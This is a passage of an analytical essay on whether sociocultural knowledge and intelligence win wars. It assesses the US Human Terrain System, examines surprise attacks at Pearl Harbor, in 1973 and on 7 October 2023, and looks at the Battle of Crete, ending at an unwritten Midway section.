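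In Babaji, more than 30 interviews suggested that people sided with whoever seemed to be in control. If so, seed and fertilizer would not win over a farmer who expected the Taliban back by winter, but soldiers who stayed might. A brigadier could act on this to some extent by keeping soldiers in a village he had planned to leave. But he couldn't decide how many troops Britain sent to Helmand or when they would go home, which presumably mattered most to farmers trying to guess who would be in control in five years.

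The finding also casts some doubt on the interviews behind it, because people who side with whoever is in control have good reason to tell an armed patrol what it wants to hear. If they told Evans's team that they went along with the stronger side, they may have been telling the truth or just giving the safest answer.

### What commanders thought of their teams

Four groups of researchers assessed the program. Faculty from West Point, the US military academy, assessed it in Iraq in 2008. Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives, which had mostly heard anecdotes, ordered an independent assessment in 2009. The Center for Naval Analyses completed one in November 2010. In 2011 the Institute for Defense Analyses completed a study of teams in Afghanistan, and researchers at the National Defense University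 published the longest of the four assessments in 2013.

All four research groups interviewed commanders, mainly of brigades. *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (Davies, 2013) reports that most commanders in each of the first three studies valued their teams. In the fourth study, which Davies co-wrote, a large majority thought their teams were effective. According to Price, commanders told the researchers that the teams had helped them use force less often, design better projects and get more out of meetings with local leaders.

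The samples were small, and one that Sims mentions included only nine commanders. The Army command that ran the program gave the Center for Naval Analyses little help and the National Defense University none. Commanders seem to have judged the teams more favorably than the teams' own members did, perhaps because commanders saw the briefings while team members knew how they had gathered the material.

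The National Defense University researchers also found that a brigade's area contained too many people for a small team to describe fully and keep the description current. They concluded that even the best teams couldn't cover it well enough "to make a major difference for a brigade commander". One commander compared using a team this way to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun. This finding is consistent with most commanders being satisfied, since a commander can be grateful for an adviser who helps him avoid a few blunders even if his control of the province is no firmer.

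To show that the teams affected the war, researchers would have needed to know what would have happened without them, which commanders could not observe. A commander whose area became calmer may credit the team. But violence in Iraq fell sharply from 2007, for reasons scholars still dispute, so even a useless team that arrived in Baghdad that winter would have seemed to work. If the area became more violent, the commander may say that it would have been worse without the team, and nobody can prove otherwise.

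The West Point researchers interviewed some commanders who had no team, which let them compare officers' accounts but not outcomes in their districts. A simple comparison of districts could also mislead, because the teams were not assigned at random. It would make the teams look harmful if they tended to go to the most violent places, and better than they were if they went to the commanders most eager to work with civilians.

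The Army missed a good chance to test whether Human Terrain Teams helped brigades. It had five teams and many more brigades that wanted one, so it could have assigned the teams by lottery and compared brigades with and without them over the planned two-year trial. Five teams might have been too few to detect anything but a large effect, but the trial would have produced some evidence before the Army bought another 21.

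The teams' findings changed some decisions, which is better evidence than satisfaction. Davies describes a team member in Afghanistan who traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with them. Another found that the Army's purchases of building material for a base were raising local prices so much that people thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Both discoveries led to changes across the command. In both cases a commander learned something new and acted differently as a result, as the formula requires.

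Pierce and Kerr, who served on a team in north-east Baghdad, give a more political example. Their team noticed that the elected local councils had no control over the officials who ran services, because those officials answered to the central bureaucracy. On the team's advice, the brigade stepped back so that the councils would deal with the Iraqi government directly instead of through the Americans. The team also arranged six dinners during Ramadan to bring council members, sheikhs, Iraqi officers and American commanders together. Pierce and Kerr believe this built lasting trust, but they were judging their own work, and they concede that the effect on local government may remain unknown for at least a generation.

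### The critics and their answers

Ben Connable, a Marine officer who had served three tours in Iraq, made the main military case against the program. Connable (2009) called it a costly quick fix that drew attention away from training the Army's and Marines' own people. The services already had foreign area officers, who learn a region's languages and live there, and units that worked with civilians. He thought the program's advertised successes, such as giving villagers a volleyball net, showed common sense rather than expertise. Marines in western Iraq had been meeting tribal leaders since early 2004 without advice from social scientists.

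Davies replies that the military needed this ability at the time and didn't have it. Connable's own figures support Davies, at least for the short run. In 2003 the Marine Corps had fewer than 20 active foreign area officers for the Middle East, and about half of them were too senior to serve with a unit or held posts they couldn't leave. But Connable worried mainly about the next war, and the Army did close the program in 2014, keeping an office of about half a dozen people.

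Colonel Gian Gentile argued that the teams were ineffective, partly because their academics often knew little about Iraq or Afghanistan. Davies answers that Gentile relied on the biography of a single former member, and that the Center for Naval Analyses had found very few anthropologists in the program. This is a weak rebuttal because the Center also found very few people with degrees or experience in the region, which was Gentile's point. Davies has a better argument in the irrigation and building-material cases, where neither researcher was an expert on Afghanistan. A good interviewer with no regional training can evidently discover useful things, though we can't tell from two cases how often this happened.

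The American Anthropological Association's executive board declared its disapproval of the program in 2007, arguing that people can't freely agree to an interview with someone who arrives with armed soldiers, and that the Army might use their answers to choose targets. In 2009 an association commission concluded that research isn't legitimate anthropology if a military mission determines its questions, it has no outside review, and it takes place under possible coercion. This criticism concerns the quality of the research as well as its ethics, because frightened people are less likely to give reliable answers.

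Practice varied widely between teams. Krohley's team never asked for names during house searches, and he thought the work ethical even though he was openly there to help one side win. Evans's interview forms, however, recorded a person's name, tribe and map location. One social scientist in Afghanistan admitted to Sims that interviews had often yielded information about Taliban movements, which the researcher quietly passed on. Another, Jennifer Clark, said that plenty of teams "went to the dark side", although Sims found few definite examples.

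The program's first manager objected that critics wanted proof that nobody could ever use its work to target anyone, and said most major works of anthropology would fail that standard. That is a fair point about published books, but they don't usually contain recent map references. The program introduced ethical certification and peer review only after July 2010, according to MIPB's *HTS Director’s Message*, more than three years after the first team deployed.

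According to Price, the sociologist Paul Joseph concluded that the program failed because it did not alter the war's strategy. Price defends it by citing what brigade commanders said and the Army's willingness to keep paying for it despite years of bad publicity. The two men hardly disagree, because a team can help a brigade commander without affecting what presidents and generals decide. Joseph's standard does seem harsh for a few hundred people whose job was to advise brigades, but it is the right one for judging strategic success.

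### Did the Army gain the knowledge?

The simplest explanation for the program's modest results is that most teams never understood their areas well. The designers wanted researchers who spoke the local language, but many teams depended on interpreters, often ones other units had rejected. In southern Afghanistan, these interpreters might be young men from Kabul who spoke Dari well but only enough Pashto, the local language, to pass a simple test.

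Sansom's story from 2008 shows what a bad interpreter could do, though it involves an ordinary platoon rather than one of the teams. The soldiers went to the Afghan village of Mangritay to ask about rocket attacks. An elder told them that there was no security there at all, but the interpreter rendered this as "We are fine; there are no problems here." The elder also pointed towards the ridge from which the Taliban were probably firing, and the interpreter left that out. The platoon leader went away angry, and a week later more rockets came from the same area.

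Recruitment made the program's problems worse. Green reports that in its rush to expand, the program often hired people without interviewing them, and its high salaries attracted both experts and completely unqualified people. In 2009 it converted its deployed staff from contractors into government employees so clumsily that more than a third of them quit. Green argues that new management, which hired more strictly and dismissed more than a dozen employees, had turned the program around by 2012, but by then the Americans had left Iraq.

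Even good researchers had little time. Team members usually stayed nine months, while Marines stayed seven and soldiers twelve. One social scientist told Sims that you finally understood the place just as you boarded the plane home. Researchers also spent much of their time trying to get a seat in a convoy. In Khost, one anthropologist estimated that an hour of interviews took 10 to 12 hours of effort. In northern Iraq, the Marines guarding Clark would not let her move more than a boot's length from one of them. She discounted most of what people told her on that mission because she was sure many of them weren't being honest.

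Complaints from the time suggest these weren't isolated problems. *An Operator's Guide to Human Terrain Teams* (Nigh, 2011) quotes a soldier in Afghanistan who had orders to get to know the people of a village. "I have no idea who these people are, what they want," he said in February 2010, three years after the first team arrived in the country.

*What We Need to Learn*, a 2021 review by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, describes the same ignorance on a national scale and compares the constant turnover of staff to "annual lobotomies". American officials promoted formal courts in a country that settled 80 to 90 per cent of its disputes informally, gave Afghan forces equipment they could not maintain, and empowered strongmen who preyed on the population. Some projects meant to calm local conflicts inflamed them, and some money reached the insurgents.

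Some of this may be hindsight, since the inspector general published it as the Afghan government was collapsing, and people who have to explain a failure are quick to blame ignorance. But several of his examples don't depend on how the war ended. In 2002, anyone could have looked into how Afghans settled disputes, and officials would have been just as wrong about it if the Taliban had lost.

The review is therefore good evidence that the United States as a whole lacked sociocultural knowledge of Afghanistan for most of the war. It doesn't show that this knowledge would have produced a victory. The finding also doesn't apply to every district, because a team in Tissa Nissan worked out what was going on there.

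### Knowledge that went unused

Tissa Nissan fits a different explanation, that the Army learned things but didn't act on them. Sims also describes a team in Helmand that wrote a detailed report before the 2010 offensive to retake the town of Marjah, pointing out mistakes in the planning, but the Marines found it too long. Another team in Afghanistan asked local people who worked on its base how the soldiers treated them, and much of the feedback was unflattering. The battalion's commander saw the value of the team's report, but his second-in-command argued to the team that the Afghans were wrong.

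Some of this was the researchers' fault. Military staffs wanted short answers by a deadline, and academics who began with theory lost their attention. Sims tends to blame the academics in such cases. But better writing would not have helped Krohley, because officers already understood his short briefings. He warned a brigade that a policy would fail, but the brigade had no power to drop it.

Another team also warned about the Sons of Iraq. In the autumn of 2008, it surveyed 503 people in Salah al-Din province, north of Baghdad, most of them members of the guards, about what they expected once the Iraqi government took over the program. The Americans had assumed that guards who didn't get into the police would accept humbler work rather than fight. The team concluded that a minority would probably return to crime or the insurgency if the program simply ended. Because the team wrote down its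 expectation beforehand, we can judge its understanding without knowing how the war turned out. At least some teams therefore knew useful things early enough to act on them.

### Good advice in a war that was going badly

It may also be that commanders used the teams' advice, that the advice was good, and that the outcome of the war depended on other things. The district with the irrigation workers was presumably better off after the soldiers stopped interfering, but a better water supply in one district could not have prevented the Taliban from retaking the whole country in 2021. The teams could help a brigade stop making enemies, but they couldn't make the Afghan government honest, close the border with Pakistan, or influence how long the Americans stayed.

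The elder at Mangritay had explained the problem, but the platoon leader never heard that part of the conversation. The elder compared the Taliban to ants that steal wheat, because there were too many to stop. He knew that cooperating would bring his people more help from the Americans. But the Taliban would be there long after the Americans had gone, and would kill those who had cooperated.

A good interpreter would have told the platoon about the ridge and perhaps ended the rockets for a while, which would have been a tactical success. He would also have told the platoon leader why the village wouldn't cooperate. But without enough soldiers to protect the village for years, the platoon leader could only have used that knowledge to understand why his soldiers were losing. He needed both knowledge and force, since more soldiers without the knowledge might have guarded the wrong valley.

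None of the three explanations covers every case, but some explain more than others. Ignorance was the most common problem, and it probably accounts for most of the teams that achieved nothing. It can't have been the only obstacle, because even where teams understood their districts, as in Tissa Nissan, results improved only when a brigade commander had the power to fix the problem. Lack of knowledge often held brigades back on small matters like wells and prices, but usually not on large ones, where knowing more would not have changed their orders or their departure date.

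The Human Terrain System is a poor test of whether understanding leads to strategic success. Its teams mostly studied the population and told commanders much less about what the Taliban or the Iraqi militias were planning. The teams reported to brigades, which did not set the aims of the war, and the Army never arranged a comparison that could show whether the program had an effect. Even if the United States had won both wars, the program would be no better as evidence that sociocultural knowledge wins wars.

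The Human Terrain System shows how hard it is to acquire local knowledge quickly. Even with up to $800 million and the support of senior generals, the Army struggled to get people who could speak to Afghans into conversations with them for an hour at a time. The closest thing to a test of whether such knowledge improves strategy is Krohley's work in Tissa Nissan. His team found out why the district was violent and told the right officers while there was still time to act, but the strategy didn't change. However, this was one district for less than a year, and the evidence of what the team understood comes mainly from Krohley, who led the research.

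## Surprise attacks on states that already held the evidence

Krohley's team worked out why Tissa Nissan was violent, but the brigade it advised had no power to change course. A government facing an attack is usually better able to act, because it commands the troops it would need and has every reason to use them. Yet many governments have suffered warning failures, which are surprise attacks that succeed even though the defender had collected signs of them. These cases also left many dated intercepts, memos and orders to judge them by.

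Evidence has to get through six steps before it can stop an attack:

1. collection: someone obtains a photograph, an intercepted message or a stolen plan;
2. interpretation: an analyst works out what it means;
3. delivery: the analysis reaches someone with the authority to act;
4. belief: that person finds it credible enough to worry about;
5. decision: he or she orders a response;
6. forces in place: troops, ships or aircraft get to the right spot in time.

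If each of the six steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six succeed about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Suppose instead that leaders believe a true warning only one time in five. The defender then stops about 12 per cent of attacks. Perfect collection would raise this only to 13 per cent, while leaders who believed true warnings nine times in ten would bring it back to 53 per cent. A government in this position would gain more from getting its leaders to believe true warnings than from buying more satellites. The steps aren't actually independent, though. An analyst who expects her superiors to scoff may soften a warning or never send it, and collectors tend to look where their leaders tell them to.

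### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how a defender can hold the evidence and still be surprised. When Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages for more than a year. Wohlstetter used "signal" for a sign that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In her view, the Americans had plenty of signals but could tell them from the noise only after the attack, when they knew what to look for.

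In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight this looks like a request for a target map. But at the time Tokyo was also asking other consulates about ships in other ports, so an officer could take the message for unusually thorough spying. Many other signs pointed to the Philippines, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies, and Japan did soon attack all three.

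Washington also didn't regularly share the decoded messages with the commanders in Hawaii. It warned them of war on 27 November, but the navy's warning listed likely targets in South-East Asia. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that sentries could guard them, which made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators saw a large formation approaching, but the officer they telephoned assumed it was a flight of American bombers due from California. Washington sent a last warning by commercial telegraph, which reached Short after the raid.

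Because of noise, even good analysts can issue mostly false warnings when attacks are rare. Suppose an enemy is about to attack in one month out of a hundred, and analysts give warning in 90 per cent of those months but also in 10 per cent of the quiet ones. Over 10,000 months they would issue 90 true warnings and 990 false ones, so only one warning in twelve would be true. A leader who ignored every warning would be right eleven times in twelve. But if mobilizing the army would prevent the damage from a surprise attack, and that damage would be more than twelve times the harm of mobilizing, he should mobilize at every warning.

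The historian David Kahn objected that Wohlstetter had made the Americans sound better informed than they were. None of the messages they had decoded mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Tokyo hadn't told its diplomats about one, and the carriers kept radio silence. On this view, the failure began with collecting intelligence, and better analysts would have had little more evidence to work from. Kahn seems right that the Americans lacked evidence of the target, and Wohlstetter that they had evidence of the general danger. They knew that war was close and that Japan had carriers, but not where the carriers were.

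Japan knew exactly where the American fleet was moored at Pearl Harbor and used that knowledge to achieve one of the most complete tactical successes of the war, but it still lost the war.

### Betts and the leaders who don't listen

Richard Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it, and much less from analysts who miss the relevant data. He therefore doubted that getting better at sorting signals from noise, the remedy Wohlstetter's account suggests, would help much. On his view, the failures occur mainly at two of the six steps, belief and decision.

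Betts reviewed the usual reforms and found that most either demand more time than leaders have or replace one error with another. Worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the most dangerous reading of each sign, produces so many alarms that people stop listening, and the resulting mobilizations may frighten a nervous enemy into striking first. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, so people soon come to expect the disagreement and feel no need to answer it. Leaders can also have rival agencies argue in front of them, but this gives wrong arguments as good a hearing as right ones, and a leader who isn't an expert has trouble judging between experts.

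In two crises a year apart, officials made opposite mistakes, and a rule that prevented one would have encouraged the other. A US Senate committee blamed the American failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly on officials who chased the latest raw reports instead of reading finished analyses. In the Middle East in October 1973, as Betts pointed out, officials had disregarded fresh warning signs because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished analyses.

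Officials also have too little time to read. Even when he was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work. (An AI system could presumably read them all.) Reforms also don't last. The United States once had a senior intelligence officer responsible only for warning, but abolished the post in 2011 on the grounds that warning was every analyst's job. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that those analysts get little or no training in warning.

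Betts's argument requires only that nobody can prevent every failure, though his subtitle, *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, can suggest a stronger claim. A government might still prevent half of them. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, reports that Betts expected better procedures to bring marginal improvements. Betts also didn't blame leaders for every failure. He thought the main intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001 was that nobody had collected enough unambiguous information.

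Another reason to be cautious about the claim that leaders dismiss correct estimates is that a large intelligence service produces so many estimates that, after almost any disaster, an investigator can find one that was right. To fault the leaders, the investigator also has to show that they had grounds at the time to prefer it to the wrong ones.

### What Israel assumed about Egypt in 1973

In 1973 Israel's military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit air bases deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept". It was based on information from a highly placed Egyptian source, and for a while it described Egyptian policy correctly. But late in 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a more limited war with the weapons he had.

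Israeli analysts interpreted a year of evidence using an outdated assumption. When Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal, the analysts took it for an exercise. A young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior didn't pass the report on. Israel's leaders accepted that war was coming only when their Egyptian source said so, hours before the attack on 6 October.

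Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than in October, and when none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. According to Betts, citing the historian Michael Handel, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. He was unable to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

Israel's warning failure led to thousands of Israeli casualties, but Israel recovered and was winning on the battlefield when the fighting stopped. Egypt still got the Sinai peninsula back by treaty a few years later.

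### Hamas's plan in Israeli hands

Fifty years and a day later, on 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had obtained their plan of attack, which its officers called "Jericho Wall", more than a year earlier.

The plan's main designer was Raed Saad, head of operations in Hamas's military wing. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, which draws on evidence given to a review panel, describes how he turned the ambitions of Hamas's leaders Yahya Sinwar and Mohammed Deif into a plan to overrun the Israeli division on the Gaza border and attack deeper into Israel. Saad then opposed carrying it out, arguing that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas, and his superiors removed him from his post.

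Accounts disagree about what Israel obtained and when. Ynetnews describes a mostly conceptual version of the plan discovered in 2018 and a detailed, operational one that Military Intelligence obtained in May 2022. The Jerusalem Post treats them as two documents, a raid plan from 2018 and the Jericho Wall plan from 2022. Israel National News reports that Israel had detected the detailed plan as early as 2018. The difference matters for judging the analysts, because a single plan that Israel watched mature for four years would have been a strong sign that somebody meant to use it, while two separate plans would each have been easier to dismiss as a passing idea.

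### Who read it and who never heard of it

Ynetnews reports that intelligence about the plan reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2018. Several senior officers discussed it in the following years. Most thought it described the force Hamas hoped to build one day, not an attack it was about to launch, even though Hamas was practising the capture of bases and villages. Only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan.

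One of them, whom the press calls Sergeant V, served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. A lieutenant colonel answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." About a week before the attack, according to Hanauer and Connell, V emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior intelligence officers to say that Hamas had forces trained for the plan and was determined to use them.

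Other senior officers didn't know about Jericho Wall before the attack. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, had earlier headed Military Intelligence and Southern Command. According to Ynetnews, nobody briefed him on the plan when he visited Southern Command that month, and he first heard of it near the end of October, three weeks into the war. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports, from a classified army inquiry, that Major General Shlomi Binder, who ran the Operations Division, hadn't heard of it either.

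Some senior officers who did read the detailed plan didn't know that Israel had found the core of it in 2018. People familiar with the panel's discussions told Ynetnews that Southern Command might have asked for more troops if its commanders had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan. That is plausible, though some of those people may have a career interest in saying so.

Hanauer and Connell attribute part of this to the army's habits. Officers shared reports informally, so a warning could circulate among people who knew one another without reaching those who needed it. A rigid hierarchy also made it easy to dismiss junior staff, especially the young women who watched the border on camera and reported Hamas's rehearsals. Walla's *הלקח המושתק מה-7 באוקטובר*, a Hebrew report on inquiries into the ground forces, similarly describes an army overwhelmed with critical information that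 didn't always reach the right people.

This fits Betts only in part. Halevi never saw the estimate, so he can't have dismissed it. Many of the people who did dismiss it were intelligence officers, whose job was to produce estimates for others. Israel's failures in interpreting and delivering intelligence occurred before most of its leaders had an estimate to dismiss.

### Why it seemed unrealistic, and what the army did about it

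Hamas's plan was much bigger than anything the army had prepared for. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for an attack without warning had several dozen gunmen crossing at six to eight points. Binder's staff worked from a contingency plan for at most two crossings and 70 attackers. In its own findings, released in February 2025, the army acknowledged that it had expected no more than eight crossing points, while Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes.

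An officer could reason that Hamas had never done anything on this scale, so the document must be a fantasy. A Southern Command paper from November 2022, about 60 pages long, gave one page to a large above-ground attack and called it a "raid" rather than an "invasion". The general staff worried more about Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets and devoted most of its intelligence resources to them.

Officers also thought they knew what Hamas wanted. They believed it was deterred, preferred governing Gaza to fighting, and was looking for a long-term arrangement with Israel. Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, and Israel avoided striking Hamas to keep the two groups apart. Hamas's restraint was consistent with these beliefs, but it would also have been consistent with a movement saving its strength.

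The army discussed the plan but did little about it. The Operations Directorate discussed Jericho Wall twice in 2022, but because no new intelligence came in, it neither reinforced the border nor recommended striking first. Southern Command began serious work on the problem only in the last months before the attack. Participants at one meeting suggested returning to it "after the holidays", but Hamas attacked on the last of those holidays.

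In the final weeks before the attack, the army tried one of the reforms that Betts had doubted. It set up red teams, groups assigned to challenge prevailing beliefs, and asked them to re-examine the view that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September they reported that Sinwar was being pragmatic and didn't want escalation. The rest of their conclusions were due by November.

The army has since divided the blame widely. A committee under retired Major General Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's own investigations, noted that nobody had fully followed up signs of Hamas's growing capabilities. In the year before the attack, Hamas had improved its ability to hit observation posts with rockets and explosive drones and to breach the fence. According to a summary by Israel National News, the committee found that the Gaza Division had critical information but failed to adjust its deployments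 or raise its alert level.

In September 2026 the army dismissed the division's intelligence officer, as Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *IDF formally dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over failures preceding Oct. 7*. The officer argues that the army is punishing him for much broader failures, according to Ganot (2026) in *'Targeted killing'*. He has a point, since one lieutenant colonel was not solely responsible for two discussions that produced no reinforcements.

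### The last night

At about 9.30 on the evening of 6 October, Military Intelligence and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, noticed unusual activity in Gaza. Binder heard of it five hours later, when his counterpart at Shin Bet called. He ordered two drones to investigate, but one malfunctioned and the other took off too late. Since the reports didn't sound urgent, he called a meeting for 7.30 in the morning and a larger one for 8.30, but the attack began at about 6.30.

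Binder maintains that an emergency meeting during the night would not have changed the outcome. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right that it was too late to stop the breach. The army had only a few companies on the border that morning, and larger forces take many hours to arrive.

Smaller measures were still possible. Thousands of people were at an open-air music festival about five kilometres from the fence, and Hamas went on to kill more than 370 people there. No officer sent the crowd home and woke every soldier on the border. Doing so would have been worthwhile even for an officer who didn't expect an invasion and saw only a one-in-twenty chance of a raid, because a false alarm would have merely annoyed the crowd and disrupted the soldiers' sleep.

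### The prime minister and the chiefs

Netanyahu gave a different account of the years before the attack in a 55-page paper for the state comptroller, Israel's public auditor. He wrote that he had pressed for the killing of Hamas's leaders and that the heads of the security services had refused. ynet's *השורות שנתניהו השמיט* ("The lines Netanyahu omitted", 2026) compares this paper with the original documents. The originals show the heads of Shin Bet and the army recommending targeted killings in Gaza in April 2023. In May, Netanyahu told his cabinet that Israel had no interest in a campaign against Hamas.

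A week later, the same reporters described a July 2023 document in which Netanyahu rejected Shin Bet's proposal for a more aggressive strategy (Bergman and Rubovich, 2026, *השפעה ישירה על החלטת חמאס*). They also reported that, in a paper written after the attack, his own staff said the policy had been to preserve Hamas as an effective and restrained government in Gaza.

These episodes fit Betts's theory better than the handling of Jericho Wall does, because Netanyahu heard the advice and rejected it. But the advice was about Hamas's leaders and its growing strength, not about thousands of gunmen crossing the fence. If he had taken it, killing those leaders might have disrupted the plan or started a war in the spring with the border no better guarded.

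Hanauer and Connell mostly blame leaders, both civilians who moved intelligence resources away from Gaza and commanders who would not question their assumptions. They think Israel could probably have prevented or contained the attack by acting on the intelligence it had already collected. But they wrote before the army published its findings, and their study doesn't establish which leaders saw which warnings. The panel on Jericho Wall may not establish this either. Its mandate covers only the army, and Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff who ordered the inquiry, led Southern Command when Israel first uncovered the plan, according to The Jerusalem Post.

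### Did Israel understand Hamas?

One could object that October 7 is no test of the value of understanding, because Israel had data on Hamas but did not understand it. The army has admitted that it misjudged Hamas's aims. Retired Major General Roni Numa, who heads the panel, went further in July 2026, saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," as quoted in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He was shocked that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew the language and culture.

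The objection is partly right. Israel knew a lot about what Hamas planned and a fair amount about what it could do, but most senior officers were wrong about how its leaders thought. Having a stolen copy of the plan didn't make up for that error, because those officers were sure Hamas wouldn't carry it out.

But some people in the army did understand. Before the attack, Sergeant V, an analyst whose job was to study Hamas, correctly warned in an internal army email, written in Hebrew, that Hamas was determined to carry out the plan. Commanders didn't agree with V, but to count that as Israel lacking understanding would stretch the word to include whether commanders received, believed and acted on the warning. The objection would then be circular, because any failure to act on a correct assessment would count as a failure to understand.

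Numa's complaint about software also explains less than it seems to, because the Israelis made much the same mistake in 1973, when they had no such software and did have experienced Arabic-speaking analysts. With more listeners who knew Gaza well, Israel would probably have had more people like V, but their superiors might not have believed them.

If Israel had kept enough troops on the Gaza border, it wouldn't have mattered whether Sinwar was a pragmatist, just as the defender with two guards for two sites didn't need a spy. But Israel's leaders also faced threats from Iran, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the West Bank, and they ranked all three above Gaza. Israel couldn't be strong everywhere, so it had to guess at intentions, and it guessed wrong about Gaza.

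### Attacks that never came

The attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on Israel in 1973 and 2023 are famous because they succeeded. If a government believes a warning and moves its troops, the enemy may call the attack off, leaving historians little to study. Betts quotes the political scientist Avi Shlaim, who points out that an intelligence service that prevents a war this way seems to have made a false prediction.

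Suppose governments get good warning of 20 planned attacks. In 15 cases they mobilize and the enemy gives up, and in five they ignore the warning and the enemy strikes. Good intelligence has prevented three quarters of the attacks. But a historian without the enemy's archives will find five disasters in which leaders ignored the evidence and 15 apparent false alarms. She might conclude that warnings are usually wrong and that nobody acts on the ones that are right.

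The May 1973 alarm could belong in either group. Israel took costly precautions, and they may have been part of the reason Egypt didn't attack. Hamas also came close to launching its attack on earlier occasions. Ynetnews counts at least two, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, while the army's findings of February 2025 mention three. Israeli intelligence noticed none of them at the time, and the army says it doesn't know why Hamas held back. If Israel had reinforced the border for an unrelated reason in one of those weeks, it might have prevented a massacre without knowing it.

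The same bias can make people who never believe a warning look good. Betts retells a story about a British official who retired in 1950 after 47 years in the Foreign Office's research department, a career that spanned both world wars. He reputedly said that worriers had come to him every year with predictions of war, that he had dismissed them each time, and that he had been wrong only twice.

Case histories of surprise attacks can therefore show where the process of turning data into action failed, but not how often it works. Even for the country that was surprised, they are weak evidence of how often intelligence succeeds. The Israeli services that misread Hamas in 2023, for example, later penetrated Hezbollah and Iran with striking results. To estimate how often warnings prevent attacks, a researcher would need the attackers' own files to list every attack they seriously planned and find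 out why they dropped some of them. Few governments open those files, and armed movements like Hamas hardly ever do.

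## Wars in which one side knew the other well

Commanders sometimes get good warning, believe it and prepare. In May 1941 the British defending Crete had most of the German invasion plan two weeks in advance but still lost the island. A year later the Americans defending Midway, a tiny U.S. atoll in the Pacific, knew roughly when and where the Japanese fleet would come. They kept the atoll and sank four Japanese aircraft carriers.

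### Crete

British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading the German air force's Enigma messages and circulated the results under the name Ultra. One decrypt set out the German plan for Crete. Paratroops would seize the airfields at Maleme, Heraklion and Rethymno, dive-bombers and fighters would move in, and the rest of the air corps would follow by plane. Anti-aircraft guns, supplies and more army units would come by sea. According to *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete* (2016), Winston Churchill asked that the commanders be sent the actual text. It went out late on 6 May to Archibald Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, and Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealand general in charge of the island. The attack came on 20 May. According to NZHistory, the British lacked only the date and the relative size of the airborne and seaborne forces, and they learned of a delay from later decrypts.

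The Germans knew far less. Their intelligence service had estimated the garrison at about 5,000 men, but there were roughly 40,000 British, Commonwealth and Greek troops on the island. It also expected the Cretans to be friendly. Many paratroopers landed among soldiers who were waiting for them, or villagers armed with old rifles and kitchen knives. By the first evening the Germans had suffered terrible losses and held none of the three airfields.

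The Germans won because the defenders gave up the hill above the runway at Maleme that night. A New Zealand battalion commander had lost radio contact with two of his companies and pulled back because he assumed the enemy had overrun them, but they were still holding out. The next day the Germans landed mountain troops on the airfield under shellfire, and from then on they could reinforce faster than the defenders. The last organized resistance ended on 1 June.

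Freyberg had enough men and warning, but he was short of nearly everything else. Many of his troops had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, vehicles or radios. The last British fighters had left the island the day before the attack, so German aircraft could bomb anyone who moved by day.

But Freyberg also misread what he had been told. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, traces the mistake to a change in the German order of battle, in which a mountain division replaced one trained for air landings. Freyberg's staff concluded that the mountain troops must be coming by ship, although the Germans meant to fly most of them in. Antony Beevor, in *Crete* (1991), argues that Freyberg repeated the error on the second day, when he took a decrypt about an air landing and a few small boats to mean a major assault from the sea. He kept troops watching the coast, and the counter-attack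 on Maleme started late, partly because one battalion had to wait on the coast until another relieved it. The Royal Navy scattered the boats that night.

Freyberg's son gave a different explanation, writing that his father knew Maleme was the danger point but had orders not to move troops on the basis of Ultra alone, in case the Germans guessed that the British were reading their messages. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with Freyberg's own messages, which show that he was worried about ships. Faulkner, in *The Battle for Crete*, calls Freyberg's appointment unfortunate but grants that he was brave and popular with his men.

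The defenders of Crete knew the enemy's plans very well, but they lost partly because they misinterpreted what they knew and partly because they lacked aircraft and radios. With one more working radio, the New Zealanders might have stayed on the hill. If they had, historians would probably cite Crete as a codebreaking success.

### Midway

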